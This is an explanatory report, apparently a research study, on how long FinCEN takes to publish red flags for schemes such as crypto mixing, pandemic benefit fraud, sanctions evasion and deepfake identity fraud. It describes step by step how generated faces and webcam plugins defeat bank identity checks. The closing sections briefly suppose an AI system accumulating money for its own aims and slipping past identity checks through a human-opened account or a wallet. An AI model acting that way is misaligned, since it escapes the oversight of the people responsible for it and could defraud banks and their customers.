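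FinCEN announced a proposed measure on cryptocurrency mixing on 19 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it four days later as *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023). Blockworks' *FinCEN seeks tighter controls on crypto mixing services* described it as part of a Treasury offensive that had begun in earnest the year before. The proposal relied on Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury name a foreign bank, a country or a class of transactions as a "primary money laundering concern" and order extra reporting. The Treasury had never before used Section 311 against a class of transactions.

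Under the proposal, institutions would have had to report every transaction that they knew, suspected or had reason to suspect involved mixing with a foreign link, as the law firm Steptoe (2023) explained. The rule had no minimum amount, and each report would have included wallet addresses, the customer's internet address and a description of the activity. A suspicious activity report (SAR) requires some reason to suspect a crime, and mixing is one sign that an analyst weighs. The proposal would have required a report even without any suspicion of a crime.

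That change made the definition of a mixer very important. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026) quotes the proposal's definition as "any person, group, service, code, tool, or function that facilitates CVC mixing". CVC, or convertible virtual currency, is FinCEN's term for cryptocurrency that people can exchange for ordinary money. Mixing included pooling funds, splitting transactions, delaying a payment, swapping one currency for another and using a wallet only once, where these hid the source, destination or amount.

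Suppose an exchange had received 10,000 deposits with a foreign link in one day, and tracing software had connected 20 of them to known mixers. If another 3,000 had come from single-use addresses, which many ordinary bitcoin wallets create automatically, a cautious compliance officer might have reported 3,020 deposits instead of 20. Merriman, Vivenzio and Carter, two lawyers and a consultant, warned of this kind of defensive filing, and of institutions dropping customers to avoid the work. Coinbase, a large American exchange, objected in January 2024 that without a threshold, institutions would report transactions in bulk that nobody found suspicious.

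### The argument for privacy

People also have lawful reasons to use mixers. If an employee receives her salary in ether from her employer's public address, the employer can see what she spends it on, and anyone she pays from the same address can see what she earns. Bank customers don't have this problem, because only their bank and the authorities can see their statements. One of the users who sued the Treasury over the Tornado Cash sanctions had used the service to give money to Ukraine without exposing his other transactions.

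The Treasury has accepted part of this argument. In July 2025, the President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets wrote that lawful users may rely on mixers for privacy on public blockchains. In a March 2026 report to Congress, the Treasury also recognised legitimate uses.

Regulators reply that a mixer hides its users from the police as well as from employers and strangers. Banks protect their customers' privacy from the public but keep records that investigators can obtain, and FinCEN's rules require the same of custodial mixers. The operators of Helix and Bitcoin Fog chose not to comply. A smart-contract mixer has nobody to keep such records, and its honest users make the criminals' withdrawals harder to identify. In the example of fifty deposits, an exchange could be certain about the thief's withdrawals if he were the pool's only user, but the ten honest deposits lower its confidence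 to 80%.

One technical answer is to let honest users show where their coins came from. Tornado Cash offered a tool that produced a record linking a user's deposit to her withdrawal, which she could show to an exchange. That seems a reasonable compromise for an exchange, which could hold a doubtful deposit until the customer explained it. But it doesn't help investigators follow a thief who never shows the record.

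How much of Tornado Cash's use was criminal is also disputed. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) repeats the authorities' claim that criminals laundered more than $7 billion through the service. That figure seems close to the total that had passed through it by August 2022. The thefts that OFAC named when it sanctioned the service add up to about $560 million, or 8% of the total. A Dutch court that convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, in May 2024 put the amount laundered at $2.2 billion, a little under a third. Even 8% is a large share for a financial service, but on either figure most of the money had no proven criminal source.

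### How the government reversed itself

Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions, and on 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The developers had given up control of the main smart contracts in 2020, after which nobody could change them, shut them down or prevent anyone from using them. The court concluded that smart contracts nobody can own or control are not property, so OFAC had no power to block them. It left any change in the law to Congress. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

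The ruling did not decide whether the developers had committed crimes. Roman Storm, a co-founder arrested in August 2023, went on trial in New York in 2025. That August the jury convicted him of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Some attorneys had argued that the charges contradicted FinCEN's guidance, presumably because FinCEN had distinguished in 2019 between running a mixing service and supplying software.

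Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all counts, and she heard both sides on 9 April 2026. His lawyers argued that knowing about the misuse of software doesn't prove criminal intent. The prosecutors replied that Storm had also maintained and updated Tornado Cash and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. When Failla asked whether creating the software was a crime, a prosecutor said it was not but suggested that maintaining it could be. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, another remark by the prosecution implied that people whose coins were in the pool alongside criminals' coins, like Maria in the example above, might also be liable.

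Failla did not rule that day. Prosecutors had asked to retry the two undecided charges between 5 and 12 October 2026, even though a senior Justice Department official had said after the verdict that the department would no longer authorise new prosecutions over truly decentralised software. Crypto Valley Journal called these signals contradictory.

On 5 October 2026, just under three years after publishing its proposed mixer rule, FinCEN announced that it was withdrawing it. According to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026), the notice cited commenters' concerns about a "chilling effect on legitimate activity" and a large reporting burden. FinCEN also said it still believes criminals use mixers to hinder investigations and will continue to monitor them. As Crypto Valley Journal's *FinCEN abandons its planned crypto travel rule* (2026) points out, these objections concern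 the rule's scope and cost, and FinCEN did not claim that the laundering risk had fallen.

On 5 October FinCEN also withdrew its December 2020 plan for identity checks and reports on transactions with unhosted wallets. On 6 November FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped an October 2020 proposal on records of cross-border transfers, including those in cryptocurrency, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Crypto Brief* (2026). The change therefore reflects a general retreat from such rules as well as the particular arguments about mixers.

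### Why the red flag outlasted the rule

Because FinCEN never finalised its proposal, the withdrawal changed no institution's duties. Exposure to mixers is still a recognised risk indicator, according to National Law Review, and an exchange that has reason to suspect a crime must still file a suspicious activity report.

A red flag can remain in use when a legal dispute defeats a stronger measure, because it requires much less agreement. FinCEN's 2019 red flag does not require an exact boundary between mixing and ordinary privacy, since an analyst looks at the customer before deciding anything. An automatic reporting rule does, and FinCEN could not draw a boundary that both it and its critics accepted. Sanctions require an owner whose property the government can block, and the Fifth Circuit found none. An AI system that gathered money without a person in control could raise the same difficulty,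 and regulators would again find it easier to agree on an observable sign than on whom to punish.

The main lawsuits and the fight over the proposed rule came after 2021, so they can't explain why the first red flag took until 2019, but they did affect what followed. FinCEN's table shows that Section 311 cases against single banks took about four months from proposal to final rule for the Bank of Dandong and about five for Al-Huda Bank. The mixing proposal remained unfinished for almost three years and then disappeared.

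The date of the red flag and the date of enforcement need separate treatment. Treating the 2022 sanctions as the start of official action would put the delay at about eleven years, and waiting for a binding rule on mixing would put it at more than fifteen, with no end yet. Compliance staff at exchanges have had an official red flag to look for since May 2019, but they are now less certain how much weight to give it. In late 2022 an exchange had to block a deposit from the listed Tornado Cash contracts, whereas by late 2026 the same deposit was a reason to ask the customer questions.

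In its March 2026 report, the Treasury recommended no new restrictions on non-custodial mixers but asked Congress for a "hold law" that would let institutions temporarily freeze suspicious digital assets. Such a law could help an exchange more than a new definition of mixing, because staff would have time to ask where the coins came from before the customer moved them again.

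## How fast can red flags appear in a crisis?

FinCEN can publish red flags within about two weeks of a political event. Its alert on evasion of sanctions against Russia came out 11 days after the invasion of Ukraine, and its advisory on unlawful employment came out 17 days after a presidential order in May 2026. In the COVID-19 pandemic, FinCEN issued a first warning within three days, but it took 66 days to publish a list of red flags and 214 days to publish an advisory on unemployment insurance fraud. By then, criminals had probably taken more than $50 billion.

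These delays are measured from the event that prompted the warning, whereas those for business email compromise, ransomware and the other schemes are measured from the first known cases, so the two are not directly comparable.

| Trigger | Published | Document | Days after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 national emergency, 13 March 2020 | 16 March 2020 | FinCEN's notice on emerging scams | 3 |
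| | 4 May 2020 | FATF's report on COVID-19 risks | 52 |
| | 18 May 2020 | FinCEN's advisory on medical scams | 66 |
| | 7 July 2020 | Advisory on imposter scams and money mules | 116 |
| | 30 July 2020 | Advisory on cybercrime | 139 |
| | 13 October 2020 | Advisory on unemployment insurance fraud | 214 |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 7 March 2022 | Alert on sanctions evasion | 11 |
| | 28 June 2022 | Joint alert on evasion of export controls | 124 |
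| | 19 May 2023 | Supplement to the export-control alert | 449 |
| Executive Order 14406, 19 May 2026 | 5 June 2026 | Joint advisory on unlawful employment | 17 |

### Three days to a notice, 66 to a list

On 16 March 2020, FinCEN (2020) asked banks to get in touch if the pandemic might delay their reports, and named four emerging trends: criminals posing as health agencies, investment scams, false claims for medical products, and insider trading. The notice gave almost no signs that a bank could look for in an account, so it doesn't count as a red-flag list under the rule that a list must contain observable signs. It did ask banks to write "COVID19" in their reports, and it referred them to an October 2017 advisory on disaster fraud for other typologies, including benefits fraud.

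FATF was unusually quick this time. Its report came out two weeks before FinCEN's first pandemic advisory, whereas its ransomware red flags came 29 months after FinCEN's. But the report mainly described the threats and possible government responses, so it was closer to FinCEN's March notice than to a list of red flags for compliance staff.

FinCEN published its first list of red flags on 18 May 2020, covering fake COVID-19 tests, treatments and cures. The fourth advisory in the series, in October, covered unemployment insurance fraud (Money Laundering News, *FinCEN Issues Advisory on COVID-19 and Unemployment Insurance Fraud*, 2020). The July advisory on imposter scams had already included three signs of this fraud: an account receiving benefits for several employees, an employee receiving payments from several states, and an employee receiving several payments from a state where he neither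 lived nor worked. These first flags came 102 days after Congress expanded unemployment benefits on 27 March, and the full advisory came after 200 days.

### Most of the flags were old

FinCEN had published a very similar flag 14 years earlier. After Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma in 2005, people claimed emergency money they were not entitled to. FinCEN's *Guidance To Financial Institutions Regarding Hurricane-Related Benefit Fraud* (2006) told banks to look for several relief payments going into the same account, one person cashing several relief cheques, a shop depositing cheques made out to other people, and a cheque deposited into a new account by someone whose name differed from the account holder's. The first of these differs from the July 2020 flag mainly in referring to relief payments instead of unemployment benefits.

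That earlier list took almost six months to appear. Katrina struck at the end of August 2005, and CU Times' *FinCEN Advises Financials How to Guard Against Hurricane-Related Benefit Fraud* (2006) reported the guidance on 21 February 2006. The red flags came from a Justice Department task force that had spent the intervening months prosecuting the fraud. In 2020 FinCEN could point banks to existing typologies on the third day of the emergency because other officials had already done that work after earlier disasters.

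FinCEN's *Advisory on Cybercrime and Cyber-Enabled Crime Exploiting the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020), issued in July, also relied heavily on earlier guidance. Its footnotes refer banks to the agency's 2010 report on identity theft, its 2011 advisory on account takeover, and its 2016 and 2019 advisories on business email compromise. The pandemic version of email compromise differed mainly in that the false supplier, often of medical goods, blamed the new account number on the pandemic instead of an audit. A bank that already questioned new account numbers for familiar suppliers could catch this without new advice.

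### The Russian alert came before the evasion

The March 2022 alert differs from all the others because FinCEN had few cases to describe. Reg Report's *Alert highlights Russia sanction evasion ‘red flags’ for institutions to anticipate* (2022) quotes FinCEN as saying it had "not seen widespread evasion" of the sanctions by methods such as cryptocurrency. FinCEN still gave examples of red flags and told all financial institutions to be vigilant against attempts to evade the new restrictions.

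FinCEN could do this because sanctions evasion was already a well-known crime. The United States had sanctioned Russian individuals and companies since the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and had much longer experience with other countries. Officials knew how sanctioned people hide assets, and after the invasion they knew who would soon have a reason to try. The publication lag was therefore at most 11 days, and may have been negative, depending on when someone first evaded the new sanctions.

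This is the closest precedent for a warning about AI-controlled accumulation, since officials might want to publish one before they have many cases. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because FinCEN had already seen the methods, though not the new evasion.

Red flags for evasion of export controls took longer. Export controls restrict sales of goods such as computer chips, and a buyer can get around them by ordering through a company in a third country. FinCEN and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published their first joint alert on this in June 2022, four months after the invasion. In May 2023, 15 months after the invasion, they added a supplement with customs codes for nine groups of goods that Russia particularly wanted. Banks can compare these codes with trade documents, so the supplement was more useful for screening than a general warning about middlemen.

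### Seventeen days, or eight years

The 2026 advisory concerns employers who hire workers without US work permission, and the brokers who help pay those workers. For example, a construction company may want to pay wages without payroll taxes. A labour broker sets up a shell company, a business that exists mostly on paper, and the construction company writes it cheques for plastering or painting. The broker cashes them, keeps a fee of 4% to 10%, and passes the rest to the workers in cash, small cheques or payment-app transfers. He may also buy an insurance policy for a handful of workers and rent it to companies that employ hundreds.

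This scheme predates 2026. FinCEN (2026) describes two people who ran shell companies of this kind from 2015 to 2022 and cashed about $89 million in cheques from construction subcontractors. The Justice Department put the loss to the United States at more than $38 million. FinCEN published a notice on the scheme in August 2023. Counted from the start of that one case, the delay was about eight years, similar to the delay for mixers and a little longer than that for ransomware.

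FinCEN acknowledges that many of the 18 flags build on the 2023 notice. Banks were also already reporting the scheme in large numbers, flagging over $2.5 billion of suspicious activity in 2025. FinCEN therefore only had to extend an existing list in the 17 days after the executive order. The 2023 notice covered construction, and the new advisory adds agriculture, domestic service, hospitality and staffing firms.

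Even so, 17 days is quick for a document that four agencies issued together, in coordination with the tax authorities. Treasury staff may have started before the president signed the order, since they presumably knew it was coming. The order also required FinCEN to amend its rules on how banks identify and check customers. After the advisory came out, Mondaq (2026) reported that FinCEN had not yet taken regulatory action on that instruction.

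### What made these cases quick

All three cases had an official start date, so nobody had to decide whether scattered complaints amounted to a new type of crime. That decision delayed guidance on business email compromise and pig butchering. Every agency also knew the government's new priorities from the president's emergency declaration, the invasion and the executive order. Because the 2026 order required the advisory, FinCEN had no choice about the subject and little reason to wait for more evidence.

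FinCEN does not always need an order from above to act quickly. On 15 July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of well-known people and companies and used them to ask for bitcoin, promising to send back double. FinCEN issued an alert the next day. It could probably move this fast because the trick was old and the attack was so public.

A dramatic event does not always bring quick guidance either. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, FinCEN took six months to update its ransomware red flags, perhaps because banks had the old list in the meantime. There are too few cases to be sure which condition matters most, but it seems to be having existing flags to reuse. FinCEN had them in each of its fastest cases, and guidance took much longer when officials had to work out new ones, as they did after Katrina.

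### Were the quick flags any good?

The 2026 list is fairly detailed, even though it was produced quickly. It sorts the flags by type of customer, with eight for individuals, five for large companies and five for small ones. A bank could turn several of them into monitoring rules. For example, a small company might issue many cheques for under $1,000 to many different people who cash them, or a large one might make payroll tax deposits well below what its size would suggest. Other flags need outside information. A bank can't learn from its own records that a customer has a history of immigration violations at its worksites, and it may not know what insurance a customer has bought.

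The harder problem is that honest customers fit many of the flags. Seventeen of the 18 apply only to the five industries, which employ many people legally. Suppose a farm pays 150 seasonal workers about $600 each by weekly cheque, and some of them have no bank account and cash their cheques. The farm would exactly match the flag for small cheques. According to another Mondaq briefing, legitimate customers may lawfully do what FinCEN describes, and the flags are a reason for closer checks.

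Three of the flags also mention the Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the tax authorities issue to people who can't get a Social Security number. One describes a worker in one of the five industries who opens an account with an ITIN and uses the account almost only to send money abroad. That description could fit almost any migrant worker who supports a family at home. Having an ITIN is not evidence of payroll fraud, although, as FinCEN points out, it doesn't show that someone may work legally.

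The emphasis on ITINs came from the executive order, which identified their use as a possible reason for extra checks. Goodnack (2026), in *FinCEN Advisory Raises Screening, Fair Banking Concerns*, accepts using the advisory to find payroll fraud, shell companies and identity theft, but objects that banks may conclude that "ITIN customers equal higher risk" and shut out a whole group. FinCEN told banks to weigh the ITIN alongside everything else they know about the customer, and said that no type of customer presents a single level of risk. A cautious compliance officer may still find it easier to refuse the account.

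This seems to be a drawback of writing guidance in response to a political instruction. Some flags may reflect the concern behind the instruction more than the crime. If FinCEN started from reports and cases instead, each flag would have to appear in them.

The hurricane guidance shows a different limit. FinCEN gave $2,000 and $2,358 as examples of repeated amounts because relief payments of those sizes were turning up in fraudulent accounts. Few honest customers would have received several deposits of exactly $2,358, so the flag was very precise, but it was useless for the next disaster, when the payments would be different. The flag for several people's benefits going into one account was still used in 2020, probably because it was more general.

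### What unemployment fraud cost before October 2020

The unemployment advisory is the best test of whether a delay of months matters, because there is an official estimate of the losses. In September 2023, GAO estimated that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion of the unemployment benefits paid from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the total.

GAO's percentages imply that total benefits were about $900 billion. The federal government spent about $470 billion on unemployment benefits in the budget year ending 30 September 2020, little of it before the pandemic. So about half the money had gone out before FinCEN published its advisory. If fraud took the same share throughout, criminals had already received between $50 billion and $68 billion. The true amount could be higher, since states were rushing to pay new kinds of claims at first, but no official figure covers only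 the period before the advisory.

Even the lower amount is about eight times the $6.2 billion that victims had reported losing to cryptocurrency investment scams by the time FinCEN published its pig-butchering alert. The comparison is rough, because GAO tried to estimate all the fraud and the FBI counts only what victims report. Still, a delay of 200 days in a crisis can cost more than a delay of years elsewhere. On the lower estimate, criminals took about $250 million a day over those 200 days, or about $1.75 billion a week.

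Earlier red flags would have prevented only part of these losses. Banks already had the 2017 disaster advisory, and from July they had three flags for unemployment fraud. But state agencies decided who received benefits, and banks saw only the deposits. Suppose a thief had 30 stolen identities. If he sent all 30 payments to one account, it would match the older flag for benefits in several names, and a bank with a suitable rule could stop him quickly. If he opened an account for each identity, each would look like the account of someone who had lost a job, as millions of people had. State agencies were better placed to catch that kind of fraud by checking the claims.

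### Where the speed runs out

In 2020, a thief who wanted 30 accounts could try to open them online, since many banks had moved their identity checks there. FinCEN's cybercrime advisory covered this, and its flags come closest to describing a new method. FinCEN told banks to look for identity documents with blurred or distorted areas around the face, and for photographs with odd colouring at the edge of the face or double lines along its features. These flags came out 139 days after the emergency declaration, a much shorter delay than for any list covering a new scheme, measured from that scheme's first cases. But forged identity photographs were already familiar, and FinCEN cited its own 2010 report on identity theft for more examples. The flags also work only against poor forgeries.

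The ransomware case in the same advisory is evidence that red flags do not generally appear quickly. FinCEN wrote on 30 July 2020 that it had received numerous reports that year of ransomware attacks on medical centres and local governments, and that the attackers almost always wanted cryptocurrency. The crisis may have sped up FinCEN's first red flags for ransomware payments, which followed two months later, but they still came seven years after CryptoLocker.

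The quick documents therefore suggest that FinCEN can describe a known crime in new circumstances within days or weeks, because the work of recognising it is already done. FinCEN did not do this in any of the three cases for a method that nobody had analysed before.

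## What does the 2024 deepfake alert show about AI-related crime?

FinCEN published its first red flags for deepfake fraud on 13 November 2024. About five years earlier, in 2019, criminals had reportedly cloned a German executive's voice and persuaded his British subordinate to send them $243,000. Most of the nine flags help a bank notice when a customer isn't the person in their identity documents. None would have helped with that payment, because the British company was a genuine customer and its own employee sent the money. The alert also covers only people who use AI tools to commit fraud, not AI systems that act on their own.

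### How a generated face passes an identity check

A criminal may want to receive stolen money in an account under a name that doesn't lead back to him. American banks must verify a new customer's identity, and one way is to ask for a government photo ID. Customers who apply online may have to upload a picture of the ID and then a photo or short video of themselves. The criminal might face four checks.

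1. The bank compares the name, date of birth and Social Security number with existing records. He enters details stolen from a real person.
2. Software examines the driving licence. He has taken an image of a real licence and replaced the face with one from an AI image generator.
3. Software compares the face on the licence with the face in the new photograph. They match, because he generated both.
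4. The bank asks for live video. He uses a webcam plugin to play a video he prepared earlier, or claims that his camera keeps failing and asks to finish some other way.

The third check is weak because the bank compares two pictures that the same person supplied. A skilled forger could always exploit this, but FinCEN (2024) observed that criminals now use generative AI to cut the cost, time and resources they need.

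FinCEN's analysis of banks' reports indicated that criminals had opened accounts with fake identity documents and used them to launder money from cheque fraud, loan fraud, online scams and other crimes. Banks often discovered the fakes only when they reviewed a customer's account-opening documents a second time. A reverse image search might then trace the customer's photo to an online gallery of AI-generated faces. By then, stolen money may already have passed through the account.

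### A voice that the employee knows

Companies that fear business email compromise often confirm payment instructions by telephone. A cloned voice defeats that check if the employee relies on recognising the speaker. In the 2019 case, the British victim recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, according to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. AML RightSource, a compliance firm, says the victim was the chief executive of an energy company and thought he was talking to a colleague at its German parent.

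Cloning a voice already took little recorded speech in 2020. Bateman cites a commercial seller's claim that it could copy a voice convincingly from five minutes of speech and passably from one. During a call, the criminal could type what the voice should say, and the victim might blame any flaws on a bad line. However, an employee who hangs up and calls his boss on a number he already has is still fairly safe, because a cloned voice doesn't redirect the call.

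Bateman suggested that a more ambitious criminal could swap faces in a live video call, where poor picture quality would hide mistakes. In February 2024, CNN reported that a finance worker in Hong Kong had paid $25 million after a video call with a deepfake "chief financial officer". FinCEN cited the case in a footnote to its alert.

### When did the scheme begin?

The 2019 fraud is the earliest documented case, but the evidence that it involved AI is not very strong. Bateman wrote only that the criminals "apparently" used voice cloning, and he cited the victim's insurer for the view that they probably used commercial software. He also noted that skilled human impersonators can mimic voices without AI. The table lists the time between the alert and this case, and between the alert and later steps, several of which come from FinCEN's footnotes.

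| Date | Step | Time before the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Voice-clone fraud takes $243,000 | 4 years 10 months to 5 years 10 months |
| July 2020 | Bateman's paper on deepfakes in finance | 4 years 4 months |
| 2023 | Reports of suspected deepfakes to FinCEN begin to rise | 10 to 22 months |
| March 2023 | Federal Trade Commission warns consumers about AI in family-emergency scams | 20 months |
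| September 2023 | FBI and two other agencies publish advice on deepfakes for organisations | 14 months |
| February 2024 | CNN reports the $25 million fraud | 9 months |
| March 2024 | Treasury reports on AI risks in financial services | 8 months |

Counted from 2019, the publication lag is longer than for business email compromise and shorter than for ransomware. But most of the published flags concern identity checks at account opening, and FinCEN says reports of deepfakes began increasing only in 2023. One to two years is therefore a fairer measure of how quickly FinCEN responded to banks' reports.

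FinCEN's July 2020 advisory on pandemic cybercrime is arguably an earlier list, since it had flags for identity photographs with blurred faces or double lines. If those count, the lag from the 2019 case falls to between 7 and 19 months. But they applied to altered photographs in general, so November 2024 better fits the strict rule that a list must name the scheme.

The lag has arguably not ended for payment fraud that uses a cloned voice. FinCEN described this fraud in 2024 but gave no red flags for recognising the resulting payment. Banks still have to rely on the older red flags for business email compromise, such as a familiar supplier with a new account number.

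### What FinCEN told banks to look for

The alert describes two ways criminals use AI-generated media. The first is to get past a bank's identity checks with fake documents, photographs and videos. The second is to deceive bank customers and employees, for example by imitating the voice of a relative in trouble or an executive who wants a payment. The alert also lists nine red flags.

- In the documents: a photograph that shows signs of editing or doesn't fit the customer's stated age; identity documents that contradict each other; a face that also appears in a gallery of AI-generated faces; a photograph or video that detection software flags.
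- During the checks: a webcam plugin, or a request to switch to another channel after too many glitches; a refusal to use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message, besides the password); written answers that software identifies as AI text.
- In the account: a location or device that doesn't fit the customer's documents; a new account with rapid transactions, large payments to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges, or many rejected payments.

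Only the last flag concerns transactions, and it would fit most accounts that criminals open to move stolen money, with or without AI. By contrast, nine of the fifteen flags for pig butchering could in principle become monitoring rules. The deepfake list is mainly useful to staff who open accounts.

Earlier in the alert, FinCEN mentioned two other signs that it left out of its final list of red flags. One is money that leaves immediately after a deposit by a hard-to-reverse route, such as an international transfer. The other is apparent coordination among several similar accounts. Coordination may be the more useful sign, since a criminal who can generate one convincing identity can generate fifty. Each account might pass inspection alone, but fifty accounts run by one person will probably behave alike. A bank that copied only the final list into its procedures would miss both signs. The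 law firm Arnold & Porter included the quick withdrawals among the red flags in its summary, *FinCEN Issues Alert on the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes* (2024).

FinCEN asked filers to use the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD", together with any terms for the underlying crime.

### Which of Bateman's scenarios came true?

Bateman described ten ways criminals might use AI-generated media against people, companies, markets and regulators. He drew on a February 2020 meeting of more than thirty experts, who disagreed sharply about how serious the threat was. The table compares his scenarios with FinCEN's alert.

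| Bateman's scenario | In the 2024 alert? |
|---|---|
| Identity theft, including bank accounts under false identities | Yes, for the accounts, from banks' own reports |
| Imposter scams with the voice of a relative or official | Yes, for relatives, as something scammers may do |
| Payment fraud against companies | Yes, from press and government accounts |
| Extortion with fake sexual images | No |
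| Six scenarios that involve market manipulation, bank runs or false government actions | No |

The evidence is strongest for the false accounts, which Bateman covered in one sentence. He wrote more about cloned voices and doubted that deepfakes would displace simpler methods of identity theft. The South China Morning Post was also sceptical. It found little evidence, in an article that quotes him, that scammers could easily fool facial recognition systems.

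The alert's lack of market scenarios is not evidence that Bateman was wrong. FinCEN worked partly from suspicious activity reports, and a bank would be unlikely to file one about a false video that moved a share price. Extortion could well appear in customers' payments, and FinCEN covered financially motivated sextortion in a separate notice in September 2025.

Bateman's identity-theft scenario describes how the fraud would work but not what a bank would see, so it could not have served as a red-flag list. But he noted that tools for detecting AI-generated photographs and text already existed. FinCEN could have told banks in 2020 to treat a warning from such a tool as a red flag, although it would have had few cases showing that banks needed the advice.

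### Was this the first guidance of its kind?

The New York State Department of Financial Services sent a letter about AI and cybersecurity to the institutions it supervises in October 2024, a month before FinCEN's alert. According to Arnold & Porter, the letter explains how institutions should apply New York's existing cybersecurity rules to AI. They should include AI in their risk assessments, control access to their systems, check their suppliers and train their staff. These are precautions rather than signs of fraud in a customer's account, so the letter isn't a red-flag list.

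Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2023), warned in September 2023 that criminals were impersonating it in emails and calls to executives and accounting staff. Its notice does not mention AI and refers firms to a technical report for recommendations. FIU Luxembourg's trend alert, *Business Email Compromise (BEC) targeting the investment sector*, covers false requests for investors' capital and falsified invoices. Luxembourg's bankers' association named deepfakes in security advice for the public on 12 December 2024, a month after FinCEN did, according to Chronicle.lu (2024).

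FinCEN's alert therefore seems to have come before any comparable list from New York or Luxembourg, and it was the first from the American FIU. Singapore or Hong Kong may have published one earlier. Hong Kong's authorities had a particular reason to act quickly, since the $25 million fraud took place there.

### What the later figures count

FinCEN does not appear to have published how many reports use its deepfake key term, though it used its pig-butchering key term to produce a study covering more than two years of reports. A deepfake count would probably be too low, because AI-generated identities can also appear in reports on other schemes. In July 2026, FinCEN (2026) issued an alert on student-aid fraud with its own key term, "FIN-2026-FSAFRAUD". Gangs enrol "ghost students" under stolen or invented identities to collect aid, and some allegedly use AI to create the identities and do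 the coursework, according to Orrick's *FinCEN alerts financial institutions of fraud schemes targeting federal student aid programs* (2026). A bank might report such a case under the new term alone.

The closest available figures come from victims' complaints. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first to separate complaints that mention AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports 22,364 such complaints with more than $893 million in losses, out of about one million complaints and $20.9 billion overall. These made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

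The FBI acknowledged that the AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell whether a voice or photograph was artificial. But the figures may also include cases in which scammers mentioned AI but didn't use it. Scammers exploit enthusiasm about AI to sell fake investments, as Mondaq's *FinCEN Sounds The Alarm On Digital Asset Investment Scam Centers* explains, and their victims might well mention AI in their complaints. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI total, leaving about $260 million for everything else, including cloned voices and forged documents.

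Neither number shows whether the 2024 alert worked. The FBI has no separate AI total for earlier years, and banks that open accounts for invented people do not usually file complaints with IC3.

### People with AI tools, not AI systems with aims

A person was behind each of these cases, whether cloning an executive's voice or seeking an account in a false name. FinCEN also assumes a human purpose when it defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". An AI system that gathered money for its own aims would fall outside the situation this definition describes.

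FinCEN's later documents also treat AI as a tool that criminals use. The users are fraud rings in the student-aid alert and criminal organisations in the September 2026 alert on scam centres. FATF has since looked at AI more broadly in a horizon scan, but a bank that suspected an AI system of acting for itself would still have no key term to use in its report.

This approach makes sense if AI mostly speeds up old crimes. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, says AI accelerates existing deception techniques rather than posing a fundamentally new threat. On that view, officials can keep the red flags for email compromise, romance scams and false accounts, and add a few for the new tools. FinCEN did much the same during the pandemic.

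Some of the 2024 flags could still catch an AI system by accident. If an AI system tried to open a bank account with a generated licence and wrote its own answers to the bank's questions, detection software might flag the photograph and the text, and the bank might file a report with the deepfake key term. But an analyst reading the report would naturally assume that a human fraudster had made the documents, as in thousands of other reports.

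The flags would not help if the system never had to pass an identity check. It might use an account that a person opened honestly before handing over the password, or keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet that anyone can create without documents. The AI-text flag is also likely to become less useful as honest customers use chatbots to write to their banks, because it would not distinguish an account holder who lets an AI assistant answer the bank's questions from an AI system with no account holder behind it.

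## Why does it take official bodies so long?

The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that FinCEN can take up to six months to prepare a complex advisory. That is a small part of the delay for most of the schemes above. The table measures each delay from the first time an official body publicly described or acted against the scheme.

| Scheme | First official public step | First red-flag list | Gap | Six months as a share of the gap |
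|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | FBI warning, December 2013 | September 2016 | 2 years 9 months | 18% |
| Ransomware paid in bitcoin | Justice Department action, June 2014 | October 2020 | 6 years 4 months | 8% |
| Mixers | FATF report, June 2014 | May 2019 | 4 years 11 months | 10% |
| Pig butchering | FBI warning, September 2021 | September 2023 | 2 years | 25% |
| Deepfake fraud | Federal Trade Commission warning, March 2023 | November 2024 | 1 year 8 months | 30% |

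Most of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone at FinCEN starts writing. Slow discovery by the government can't explain it either, because the gaps begin only after some agency had spoken or acted. A good description of a scheme, such as the FBI's early warnings to potential victims, can exist for years before anyone works out what the scheme looks like in a bank account.

### Reports arrive late and without a name

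The regulation in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* gives a bank 30 or 60 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), counted from the "initial detection" of facts that may justify one. But BankersOnline's *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock* reproduces guidance that lets the bank finish reviewing the account before the count begins.

If suspicious activity continues, a bank that follows FinCEN's suggested schedule files its first report on day 30 and its second on day 150, according to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025). FinCEN may therefore have only two reports on a customer after five months. The bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately about an ongoing scheme that needs urgent attention, but that call concerns one customer and is unlikely to reach an analyst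 looking for patterns.

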